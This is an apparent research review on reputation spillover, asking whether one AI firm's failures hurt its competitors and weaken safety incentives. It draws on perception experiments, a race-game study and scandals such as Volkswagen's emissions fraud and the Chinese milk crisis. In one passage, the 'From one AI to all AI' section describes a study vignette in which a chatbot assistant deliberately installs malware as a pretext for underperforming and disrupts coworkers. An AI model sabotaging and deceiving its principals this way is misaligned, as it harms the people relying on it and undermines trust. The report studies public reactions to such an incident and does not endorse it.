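In 2016 Arkansas used an algorithm to recalculate how much home care its disabled residents would get. It cut the allowance of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) gave 205 people a news article about her case. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and the others read an otherwise identical article that said a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person for the second group, was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky, on a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

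The Kentucky algorithm got an average rating of 5.32 and the Kentucky employee 4.84. Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference, meaning that people generalise more from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one person's failure to another person. They found nearly the same gap when they showed a representative sample of 300 Americans an article about British benefit payments (4.81 against 4.30). They also found a gap among 202 people with a background in computing who read about false fraud accusations in Michigan (5.30 against 4.78).

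In these three studies the gap was about 0.35 standard deviations, which is fairly small. If you picked one reader of the algorithm story and one reader of the person story at random, the first would give the higher rating about 60 percent of the time. The gap was larger in some later studies, up to one standard deviation. Longoni and colleagues ran 13 studies in all, with 3,724 people, and preregistered every one, putting their hypotheses and planned analyses on record before collecting the data.

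Their explanation is that people think AI systems are all alike. In one study, 502 people read about a failure in Michigan and rated how similar they thought the algorithms, or the people, doing such work across the country were. Algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 and people 4.46. This perceived similarity accounted statistically for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. Everyone was also told that 35 to 40 percent of such calculations are wrong, so the gap is unlikely to come from different ideas about normal error rates. Knowing more about AI, measured by a 16-question test, didn't reduce the gap.

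Longoni and colleagues consider the generalisation probably unwarranted, since government agencies build their own systems or buy them from different contractors. That is less true of commercial chatbots. If several travel agencies build theirs on the same company's language model, a customer may be right to distrust all of them after one fails.

The gap in these comparisons shows how much more people generalized from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. It doesn't show how much confidence in algorithms fell, because everyone read about a failure before giving ratings.

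### From one AI to all AI

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two preregistered vignette experiments, in which participants read a short invented story and answered questions about it. In the story, an office assistant deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. The software disrupts its coworkers' work, and many of them are scolded for poor performance. A control group read no bad news, only a neutral version in which the assistant installs ordinary software by the usual procedure. The assistant was a chatbot for some participants and a human for others.

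Participants then rated, again from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to behave immorally, for example by breaking the law despite orders not to, and how likely others of its kind were to do so.

| Group that participants judged | After the neutral story | After the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (experiment 1) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants (experiment 1) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
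| AIs in general (experiment 2) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (experiment 2) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In experiment 1, with 720 people, blame spread to both groups. It rose somewhat more for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant. In experiment 2, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants judged all AIs and all humans. One AI's sabotage still made people think worse of AI in general, but one human's sabotage did not change their view of humanity. The rating of the AI called Ezal rose by 2.79 points and that of all AIs by 1.10, so roughly 40 percent of the change carried over to AIs in general.

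The "double standard" in the title should be interpreted carefully. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally, though their opinion of AI had fallen. One office worker's behavior is also unlikely to change anyone's view of humans in general. An industry is a much narrower category, more like "personal assistants", and for that category the blame spread among humans too. Reputation spillovers may therefore be a normal reaction to any group whose members seem interchangeable, and AI may be an unusually broad group of that kind.

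Experiment 2 named the assistant, widened the group and asked everyone about both AIs and humans, so Manoli and colleagues can't tell which of these changes stopped the blame from spreading among humans. Their story also features an AI with bad intentions and mentions no developer. A company that tests too little is a different kind of culprit, and readers might have blamed such a company instead of the AI if the story had included one.

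### What keeps the blame from spreading

If people generalise from one algorithm's failure because AI systems seem alike, telling them that the systems differ should make them generalise less. Longoni and colleagues tested this by telling some participants that states use different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. This lowered the expected failure of another algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for another person. They also told these participants outright that the algorithms would be hard to group together, which made the instruction heavy-handed. A company that wants to distance itself from a failed rival would have to make the same point in advertisements, to people who have a reason to doubt it.

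Human oversight also removed the effect. After an algorithm in Michigan failed, people rated an Ohio algorithm 5.39 if it would make the final decision alone and 4.30 if it would only assist a person who made the decision. The 4.30 was no worse than the 4.60 they gave a person after another person's failure.

A person in charge may also take the blame. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged a technician who worked with AI support. When the technician failed, trust in the technician fell, but trust in the AI did not change significantly. A study of this size could easily have missed a small loss of trust in the AI. Still, the result suggests that when a bank or hospital keeps an employee between the AI and the customer, the employee takes some of the blame for the AI's mistakes that would otherwise fall on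 the AI industry.

Attitudes to technology in general also matter. Longoni and colleagues measured how uncomfortable 400 people were with new technology, on a scale from 1 to 5. Algorithmic transference was statistically reliable only among those who scored above 3.17, slightly below the average of 3.41. The effect could therefore weaken as people get used to AI. All 13 studies date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when few people had knowingly compared two companies' AI products. Many have now, which may make AI seem more varied to them.

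### Whether it helps to name the company

In the economic models, firms were more careful when customers could tell them apart, so it matters whether naming the company at fault limits how far blame spreads to others. The closest experimental evidence is a supplementary study by Longoni and colleagues with 299 people. Participants read that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits, then rated the chance of a similar failure elsewhere.

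People rated their expectation that another algorithm would fail at 5.14, compared with 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. They also assumed that humans had made the brand's mistakes. This suggests that blame spreads less when people see a failure as a company's mistake than when they see it as an algorithm's. But real headlines usually mention both the company and the algorithm, as in "Google's chatbot gives dangerous advice", and the study had no such condition. Readers might take that headline as news about Google or about chatbots.

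A 2021 study by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, cited by Longoni and colleagues, found that people are more forgiving of a brand when an algorithm caused the harm than when a person did. If both findings hold for AI companies, an AI failure hurts the responsible firm less than a human error would, and hurts its competitors more. Both effects would give a firm less reason to be careful when deciding how long to test.

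However, Manoli and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed a service robot less than the firm that deployed it. People may look for a human or a company to hold responsible when they know of one, but most of the experiments on spreading blame described only a nameless algorithm or assistant. These experiments may therefore overstate how far blame spreads after a failure at a famous company. On the other hand, Longoni and colleagues cite earlier research on brands in which a scandal spread to competitors when the company at fault was typical of its industry. OpenAI could be such a company, because many people think of ChatGPT first when they think of AI.

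### From opinions to behaviour

Participants gave their ratings on a seven-point scale minutes after reading the story. They were often paid less than a dollar, and their answers had no consequences for them. The ratings don't show whether they would stop buying or using AI products, which is the question in step 3. Sales after real scandals are better evidence on purchases, but some experiments come closer to measuring behaviour than others.

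Longoni and colleagues asked people whether they would apply for a public service if they needed it, again comparing those who had read about an algorithm's failure with those who had read about a person's. Those who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply. On a scale from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely), they averaged 3.15 against 2.63 for disability benefits, 3.97 against 2.93 for financial help to families, and 4.36 against 3.56 for consumer complaints. These gaps are weaker evidence than they first appear that one agency's faulty algorithm keeps people away from another agency, because the expectation that the next algorithm would fail too accounted for only about a quarter of the gap in two of the studies and 30 percent in the third. Much of the rest may be a dislike of having an algorithm decide, which people could have felt without reading about any failure.

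In *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), participants worked on several tasks with the help of algorithms. After one algorithm performed badly, they became less willing to use other, unrelated ones, according to a summary in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). This is close to what the second pharmacy firm fears, since people had used the bad product themselves and then turned away from a different one.

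Biswas and colleagues studied a single AI that corrected grammar, planned trips and answered questions about images, with a different accuracy at each job. The 240 participants carried part of their opinion of the AI from one job to the next, although it would have been rational to form a new opinion for each. For every 10 percentage points higher that a participant rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one job, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within each job, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as fast as the evidence justified.

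Because users are slow to revise their opinion of an AI, one bad answer should do less damage than people in the industry fear. But once a series of bad answers has lowered that opinion, good answers will also take longer to raise it. The experiment did not test whether beliefs about one AI spread to a competitor's, which is presumably a bigger leap than from grammar to travel within the same system.

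### Failures that look stupid

Some AI failures do more damage than others. People seem to find a mistake especially revealing when a child could have done the task, even if the AI has just solved a difficult maths problem. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) use the term "human projection" for people's assumption that tasks that are easy or hard for humans are likewise easy or hard for AI.

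They tested the idea with 414 maths problems. ChatGPT 3.5, an early version, solved 82 percent of them and the average person 67 percent, but a problem's difficulty for humans did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that were harder for humans, though their predictions for it fell with difficulty only about half as steeply as their predictions for a person. Participants also lowered their opinion of ChatGPT more after it failed at an easy problem than after it failed at a hard one.

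Dreyfuss and Raux then went beyond opinions with a field experiment on Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice on a real website. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its actual mistakes. All the answers were equally useless, but some were more understandable mistakes than others. For instance, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, a person might mistakenly explain where to install the seat, but wouldn't give advice on baby food.

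The strange mistakes reduced trust 75 percent more than the understandable ones. When participants could choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39 percent of those who had seen strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of the others. Later, 1.3 percent of the first group (about 6 people) used it, compared with 3.3 percent of the second (about 15). These are real choices, but a handful of parents could have changed the last result. Everyone had seen mistakes by Dewey, so the experiment can't show whether they also avoided other chatbots.

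A newer experiment found no clear difference between failures on easy and hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, let 577 people watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong, either the simplest or the most complicated ones. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and got to use the tool. This rule makes it best to bid exactly what you think the tool is worth.

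People who had seen one mistake bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. Mistakes on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than mistakes on complicated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that participants could easily spot the pattern of errors and so knew what to expect from the tool, even if its weaknesses differed from a person's. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complicated ones. Strange failures may therefore do the most harm among people who know AI only from the news, whom a careful company also has the least chance of winning back with a good product.

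The bids also moved little. A tool that succeeds nine times out of ten is worth 45 cents here, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25. If participants had taken the demonstration at face value, their bids would have dropped by 20 cents, but they dropped by 6. This fits the slow learning Biswas and colleagues observed. Step 2 has decent support as a claim about opinions, but these experiments give little reason to expect that an ordinary mistake will make many people give up AI.

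### A race between paid volunteers

Competitors may also take less care because of a rival's head start. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies this with a game in which two strangers each play a company developing a new technology. In every round, both choose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice, and then see the result. A safe move advances the player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. An unsafe move also earns the player slightly more in that round.

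After five rounds, the game has a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 units of game money, worth £2. If the two players tie, they split the prize. But the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback is the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. In the 60 percent version, a winner who made unsafe moves half the time has a 30 percent risk of a setback.

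The instructions imply the following average earnings per player in a game of nine rounds, the expected length.

| How the two play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe move against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always safe against a rival who makes one unsafe move | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

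A lead of half a step wins the whole prize, so a single unsafe move against a safe rival raises a player's earnings by at least two thirds, even at the highest risk. If both players are always unsafe, they end up with 7 instead of 59. In the version with a maximum risk of 10 percent, however, the two earn slightly more by always being unsafe.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the game. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The data supported neither of their two main preregistered hypotheses. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but players made unsafe choices 56 percent of the time in both. They also expected people who like to gamble to take more risks in the race, but a separate test, in which players picked one of six lotteries, did not predict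 their behaviour.

Players did respond to risk, though. After seeing these results, the researchers added the version with a maximum risk of 10 percent, in which 64 percent of choices were unsafe.

The findings that bear on step 4 come from exploratory analyses, in which researchers look for patterns they had not committed to testing. Such patterns are more likely to be due to chance. The clearest one is that players tended to copy their opponent. Players whose own last move was safe were more likely to choose unsafe next if their opponent's last move had been unsafe. The coefficient was about 0.6, which means the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high. For a player who would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe, the chance would rise to about 65 percent.

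The size of this effect depends on the statistical model. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered model allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. There, the coefficient is 0.28, so the odds are about 1.3 times higher, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). The effect has the same direction in both models, but it would be unwise to rely on the larger estimate.

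The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, even though it gave the paper its title. When both players had just made a safe move, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely significant in a model that took a player's first move into account (p = 0.048) and not significant in one that didn't (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The effect of falling behind is hard to isolate, partly because unsafe moves put a player ahead, so recklessness and a lead tend to go together. Earlier experiments on contests, which Fernández Domingos and Han summarise, give the idea more support. Participants often took bigger risks when they had little chance of winning, or when the winner took nearly everything.

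### How far the game resembles the AI industry

The biggest gap in the experiment is that no group developed the technology alone or for a smaller prize, so it can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour was due to competition. Some players may simply have preferred the option that paid more in each round. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that a player's last move depends on everything that happened before it, so the link between that move and the other player's reply doesn't prove that one caused the other.

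An unsafe player also risked only their own winnings, whereas a disaster in the race models hurts everyone. The game had no customers, and setbacks came only after the last round, so players could respond to a rival's speed but not to a rival's failure. The game therefore tests the head-start motive for step 4, but not the idea that a shared bad reputation makes firms careless.

Volunteers may not behave like companies. These players were strangers who could earn a bonus of at most £5, and each had two minutes per decision. An AI company decides on a release over weeks or months, with lawyers, safety staff and investors involved, and it will meet the same competitors again. It also has far more to lose, which might make it more careful than the players, though a market worth billions might make it less careful. The game is better evidence that people respond to what a rival does than of how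 strongly a company would respond.

Players also copied safe moves as well as unsafe ones. Those who had just seen a safe move were more likely to play safe themselves, as supporters of a race to the top would hope. To explore this, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four simple strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting either safe or unsafe. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only equilibrium strategy is to start safe and then copy. At lower risks, always being unsafe is an equilibrium. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, high risk also favours restraint.

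Even at the highest risk, most of the volunteers' moves were unsafe, although a pair that always played safe would have earned about eight times as much as a pair that never did. The model matched their behaviour best when it included a lot of random choice and gave only a slight advantage to strategies that earned more.

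## When one company's scandal hurts its competitors

Real scandals show how people spend their own money, which most of the experiments on blame could not show. When a scandal surprises the public and one company is clearly at fault, the later sales of innocent competitors are evidence about step 2 and the part of step 3 that concerns customers. The best-measured cases come from cars, milk, oil and aviation. Competitors suffered badly in some of these cases and hardly at all in others, so the lesson for AI depends on why the results differed and whether the same conditions apply to AI companies.

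### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 500,000 diesel cars with software that made them look cleaner in tests than they were on the road. Volkswagen admitted it two days later. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) examines what happened to US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, the German makes outside the Volkswagen group.

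They began with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in sales growth at the other German makes with the change at makes such as Toyota and Ford, which faced the same economy. The comparison is needed because fuel prices or the state of the economy might also have changed BMW's sales after the scandal. Suppose BMW's annual sales growth drops from 5 percent to −6 percent, while Toyota's drops from 5 percent to 3 percent. BMW's growth has fallen by 11 points and Toyota's by 2, so the scandal accounts for the other 9. This reasoning holds only if growth in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the scandal. Their growth had been similar in the years before, which supports that assumption. In the actual data, growth at the other German makes fell by 9.2 percentage points relative to the non-German makes.

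Buyers who switched away from Volkswagen complicate the comparison. Some bought a BMW, which hides part of the damage to BMW, while others bought a Toyota, which makes BMW look worse by contrast. To separate these effects, Bachmann and colleagues modeled how Americans choose cars, using each car's sales, price and features, along with surveys in which buyers named the car they had bought and the one they had most seriously considered instead. These second choices show where customers are likely to go when they lose faith in a brand. Applied to the US market of 2014, the model gave the following changes in demand for the other German makes.

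| Cause | Change in cars sold per year | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation spillover | −244,607 | −34.6% |
| Switching from Volkswagen | +77,342 | +11.0% |
| Changed taste for diesel | +1,300 | +0.2% |
| Net effect | −165,965 | −23.5% |

The spillover corresponds to a $2,057 drop in what buyers thought the average car from these makes was worth, about two thirds of the $3,057 drop for Volkswagen's own cars.

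The other German makes also gained far more than other competitors from customers switching away from Volkswagen. Volkswagen's loss of reputation raised sales of Japanese, Korean and American makes by less than 1 percent. Bachmann and colleagues expect this pattern to be common, because products similar enough to share a reputation are usually close substitutes. In such cases, a competitor's sales after a scandal will understate the damage to its reputation.

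### Reputation, diesel or suspicion

BMW and Mercedes-Benz also sold diesel cars in the United States, so their sales growth might have fallen because buyers turned against diesel, not against German companies. Bachmann and colleagues checked this by repeating the difference-in-differences comparison without any diesel cars. Sales growth at the other German makes still fell by 8.4 points. They also used their model to estimate buyers' taste for diesel separately from their taste for German makes, and found almost no change in the taste for diesel. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable turn away from diesel, so the comparison without diesel cars is the stronger evidence.

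Another possibility is that buyers suspected BMW and Mercedes-Benz of cheating too. That would be a judgment about the facts, right or wrong, rather than just guilt by association. But the university study that helped expose Volkswagen had also tested a BMW, which passed, and journalists reported at the time that the scandal was limited to Volkswagen. Google searches for Volkswagen soared, while searches for BMW and Mercedes stayed at their usual level, which is odd if people were wondering whether they had cheated too.

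Twitter posts are consistent with this. In the two weeks after the news, the share of posts that were negative about Volkswagen rose sharply. Negative posts about the other German makes did not increase, but the share of positive ones fell by 3.5 percentage points, from about 12 percent in August. People seem to have become less enthusiastic about German cars without accusing the other makers of wrongdoing. Allegations against Mercedes-Benz and BMW followed in 2017 and 2018, too late to explain these sales.

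The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The $2,057 estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and its 95 percent range runs from a loss of about $4,200 to a gain of about $100. Describing each car's features differently gave a larger effect that was significant at the 5 percent level. But an earlier version of *Firms and Collective Reputation* put the net loss at about 105,000 cars instead of 166,000, and attributed part of it to a shift away from diesel. The simple comparison of growth rates also implies a net loss closer to 9 percent than to 23.5 percent, though even 9 percent is a large loss to suffer for a competitor's actions.

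### The Chinese milk scandal

In 2008 the public learned that Chinese milk suppliers had been adding melamine, a chemical used in plastics, to diluted milk to make it appear higher in protein. The melamine damaged the kidneys of an estimated 300,000 infants, and officials linked six deaths to it. The main culprit was Sanlu, one of the country's largest dairy companies, but inspectors also found melamine in the products of many other companies.

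Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, used customs records and inspection reports to track the exports of Chinese dairy firms after the contamination scandal. Contaminated firms' export revenue fell by 84 percent relative to the national industrial trend. The effect on uncontaminated firms was 64 percent as large, so they lost roughly half of their export revenue. Some of this loss came from bans on Chinese dairy products by the United States, the European Union and others, but uncontaminated firms also lost exports to countries without bans.

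Firms that had passed a government inspection did no better than firms that the government had never inspected. Foreign buyers may not have known which firms had passed, or they may not have trusted a government whose earlier checks had missed the melamine. Either explanation suggests that an official certificate may not be enough to set an innocent company apart.

The damage was smaller in countries where people had better information about which companies were involved. New firms suffered more than established ones, presumably because buyers had little else to judge them by. The structure of supply chains also mattered, especially where separate companies produced and processed the milk, which would have made it hard for outsiders to tell whose milk was in a tin.

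Within China, the distrust lasted for years after the government declared the problem solved in December 2008. *Mistrust and Long-term Impacts of Quality Shock* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an unfinished draft, estimates that the scandal raised dairy imports by 91 percent relative to other imports in the years up to 2013. By 2020 the increase had reached 156 percent, although imported products cost at least 40 percent more.

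Chinese consumers still bought milk, however. Average consumption of dairy products fell by 15 percent between 2007 and 2013, from 8.4 to 7.1 kilograms per person, while imports per person more than quadrupled. Distrust led people to buy less dairy, as step 3 predicts, but much of its effect was to move customers to sellers outside the discredited group.

Sun and colleagues think distrust lasts longer where regulation is weak, because people doubt the authorities as well as the companies. They contrast the milk scandal with Volkswagen's, noting that Volkswagen's US market share was growing again by 2017. The comparison is weak evidence for their explanation because the scandals differ in many other ways, including the deaths of children in the milk scandal. If the explanation is right, AI companies can expect to recover more slowly in countries where few people trust anyone to check their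 products.

### An oil spill that hurt one brand

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which BP had leased, killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. It seems just the kind of event that would also hurt the reputations of BP's competitors, because petrol is much the same whoever sells it and television showed pictures of the spill for weeks.

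*Penalties for industrial accidents* (McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash, 2022) uses YouGov polls that score brands from −100 (all feedback is negative) to +100 (all positive). It compares BP with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of 15 brands whose combined score had moved like BP's before the accident. This works like difference-in-differences, but the blend gives a better match when only one company caused the scandal. BP's score fell by more than 50 points relative to the blend. It regained almost half of that within 18 months, but at the end of 2017 it was still about 15 points below the blend.

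McGuire and colleagues then repeated the analysis for eight other oil brands, including Shell, Chevron and Sunoco, comparing each with brands from outside the industry. They found no sign of a spillover. Even Arco, which had belonged to BP since 2000 but kept its own name, seems to have been unaffected. However, the test could miss a small loss at a brand that had never closely matched its comparison brands, because it measures whether the gap between them was larger after the accident than before.

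Investors were less forgiving than the public towards at least some companies. Heflin and Wallace (2017), in *The BP Oil Spill*, found that oil and gas firms drilling in US waters lost share value after the spill, but firms that had disclosed more about their environmental practices lost less. McGuire and colleagues found no significant effect on other oil companies' shares over either the two or the seven years after the spill.

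The two results are compatible if motorists blamed only BP while investors expected new rules for everyone who drilled offshore. A competitor's scandal can hurt a company that depends on public permission even when its customers remain loyal. An AI company might need permission to build a data centre or sell a medical chatbot, much as an oil company needs a licence to drill offshore.

### Why small accidents can help competitors

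Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found evidence of both reputation spillover and switching after air crashes. They reasoned that passengers who avoid only the airline that crashed will mostly switch to its direct competitors, while passengers who become afraid of flying will hurt every airline. To distinguish the two effects, they compared how each airline's share price moved with how much its market overlapped with that of the airline that crashed.

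Whether a crash hurts or helps rival airlines appears to depend on the number of deaths. In *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013) report that rivals' shares fall after large disasters but rise after crashes that kill few people. People see a small crash as one airline's problem, but a large one reminds them of the danger of flying in general.

*Do industrial incidents in the chemical sector create equity market contagion?*, by Brown, Corbet and colleagues, found the same pattern in a study of 60 US chemical accidents between 2000 and 2013 and 580 competing companies. Thirty days after an accident with fewer than ten people killed or injured, competitors' shares were 0.8 percent higher than expected from the general market's movement. They were 1.2 percent lower than expected after accidents with 10 to 99 casualties, and 5 percent lower after accidents with 100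 or more, though there were only two accidents of that size.

The percentages in this working draft are also inconsistent, since the average gain for all competitors (2.3 percent) is larger than the gain in any of the three groups. The pattern is more reliable than the numbers, mainly because it matches what Ho and colleagues found for airlines.

If AI follows the same pattern, an ordinary failure helps competitors. A chatbot that misquotes a refund policy would lose its maker a few customers to a rival and give that company a reason to test more. Only a disaster would turn people against AI companies in general. That pattern would support the warnings about an "AI Chernobyl" better than the idea that every careless release damages the whole industry.

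The experiments by Longoni and colleagues seem to contradict this, because their participants generalised from failures in which nobody died. But people can think slightly worse of a whole industry and still switch to another company in it.

### A shared label matters more than a similar product

BMW suffered from Volkswagen's fraud, but petrol sellers did not suffer from a competitor's scandal. Both findings went against what McGuire and colleagues expected. They suggested that blame should spread most easily among companies whose products are hard to tell apart, such as petrol, and assumed that Volkswagen's fraud need not have hurt BMW because cars differ a great deal.

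The German carmakers shared a label that they had spent years promoting. In a 2014 commercial, Volkswagen told viewers that the world's best cars came from Germany and asked, "Isn't it time for German engineering?" When the scandal broke, the number of American press articles that mentioned "German engineering" rose fivefold. The slogan had let each company profit from the others' good work, but it also meant that Volkswagen's scandal hurt the rest. Chinese dairy exporters also shared a label, their country of origin, whether or not they advertised it.

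Like the carmakers, many AI companies sell their products under a shared label, "AI", and journalists use the same label to describe what went wrong. A firm that sells "a tool for checking invoices" should be hurt less by a competitor's scandal than one that sells "an AI accountant", even if the software is the same. National labels might also matter. After a scandal at one Chinese AI company, foreign customers might avoid other Chinese companies and buy from American ones, just as Chinese parents bought foreign milk powder.

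Similarity still affects which companies within a group suffer most. According to Paruchuri and Misangyi's *Investor perceptions of financial misconduct* (2015), when one firm reveals financial misconduct, investors first extend the blame to its industry as a category, then judge how well each of the other firms fits that category. The other firms all tend to lose value, but some lose much more. By this logic, a scandal at OpenAI would do more harm to Anthropic and Google, which sell chatbots for the same purposes, than to a company whose AI reads X-rays. But Anthropic and Google would also be the most likely to win OpenAI's customers, and those gains might offset most of the harm to their sales.

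### When companies depend on the same supplier or material

Companies can also be blamed for using the same inputs as a company that had an accident. Diestre and Rajagopalan (2014), in *Toward an Input-Based Perspective on Categorization*, examined how investors treated 270 manufacturers after 78 accidents with toxic chemicals at other companies. The more a manufacturer used the chemical involved, the more its shares fell. The drop was larger if regulators had already sanctioned the chemical, if the manufacturer was near the company that had the accident, or if the two companies used a similar mix of chemicals. It was smaller if an association represented the chemical.

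Investors had good reason to react like this, because a chemical that explodes in one factory can explode in another. Airlines that rely on the same aircraft share a similar risk. In *The effects of negative reputational contagion on international airlines*, Collings, Corbet and colleagues found that after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Boeing's share price was significantly linked to the share prices of airlines that had ordered many of the planes.

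This is perhaps the closest parallel to AI, where thousands of businesses build products on a handful of models. Customers who avoid all the products built on a model after one of them fails are responding to a real risk, unlike the Americans who avoided BMW. A careful business can test its own product and add safeguards, but it can't fully protect itself against its supplier's mistakes. But it can change suppliers, in which case the model's developer loses business through its carelessness and step 1 becomes less plausible.

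### What buyers know about the culprit

Information seems to limit the damage, as the economic models predict. The milk scandal hurt Chinese exporters less where people knew who was responsible. Sun and colleagues similarly found that, within China, imports rose less in provinces where people seemed better informed about the companies involved, judging by internet connections and what they searched for.

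A known culprit can also draw blame away from other companies, which reduces the spillover but doesn't always prevent it. Two months after the milk crisis began, researchers asked 2,156 people in nine Chinese cities how much they blamed and trusted various dairy brands. Victoria University of Wellington's *Research into how a crisis erodes brand trust* quotes one of the researchers calling the crisis a useful example of how one brand can end up with "the lion's share of the blame". But other Chinese dairies still lost customers to imports, despite Sanlu's prominence. The Volkswagen scandal also hurt other carmakers, even though American buyers knew that Volkswagen was the company that had cheated.

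Large AI companies are probably better protected from a competitor's scandal than small ones. Reporters name OpenAI or Google when their products fail, and most customers have used at least one of their chatbots. An unknown start-up, like the new dairy exporters, has no record of its own to point to. It also can't rely on an audit or safety certificate unless customers already know and trust the issuer.

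### How competitors behaved afterwards

Bachmann and colleagues warn that a shared reputation may tempt companies to free-ride, as in the economic models, which could lead to step 4. But their study measured car sales, not how thoroughly BMW tested its engines after 2015. The other studies measured exports, imports, brand scores or share prices. They show how much a scandal hurt competitors, but not whether the competitors then became less careful.

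The little evidence on how competitors behave after a scandal comes mostly from the oil industry. After the Deepwater Horizon accident, Chevron and other companies founded a firm to contain future spills, and the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, improved its safety standards. But McGuire and colleagues found few concrete actions in several oil companies' 2010 annual reports beyond reviews of the companies' own safety systems. Shell suggested that the accident would not have happened if Shell had been in charge. The industry created no voluntary programme to prevent accidents, perhaps because BP's disaster had cost the other companies so little.

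The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India hurt the whole chemical industry's reputation, and American chemical companies later set up a body to regulate themselves. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one company's accident did more harm to other chemical firms after a major crisis, and less once this body existed.

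## When competition lowers safety standards and when it raises them

A few industries record quality directly, so researchers can compare quality at firms with many competitors and at firms with few. These records provide evidence on whether firms profit from carelessness (step 1) and whether their competitors then take less care too (step 4). The results differ by industry.

### Garages that pass cars they should fail

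New York State leaves its car emissions tests to private garages, petrol stations and dealers. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year. A station that loses a customer also risks losing repair work, which can be worth over $2,000 a year per car. Penalties are rare, and in 2010 the state revoked or suspended the licences of only 175 of roughly 11,000 stations.

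Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's competitors within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and compared cars of the same make, model, age and mileage. Each additional competitor raised the share of cars that passed by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so this increase means that about one in 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first competitor had roughly three times that effect.

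Stations in areas with many competitors might differ in other ways, so the most convincing evidence comes from cases where competition shouldn't matter. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when more stations were nearby. Competition also did not affect the results of luxury cars, whose owners seldom shop around.

The rules also made some cars easier to cheat on. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's computer memory just before the test, but several self-checks then show as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. Cars from model year 2000 or earlier were allowed up to two incomplete self-checks, and newer cars only one. Competition raised the pass rate of the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones, so a slightly stricter test was enough to nearly eliminate the effect.

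New stations responded to nearby competitors about four times as strongly as established ones did. Without a competitor nearby, new stations were stricter than average. Their leniency seems to come from having to win customers from competitors rather than from being new.

But competition explains only part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite studies of an older test, which estimate that 20 to 50 percent of cars that should fail are passed fraudulently. If the newer test is even half as easy to cheat on, weak enforcement causes most of the problem, and an extra garage nearby makes it slightly worse.

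### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

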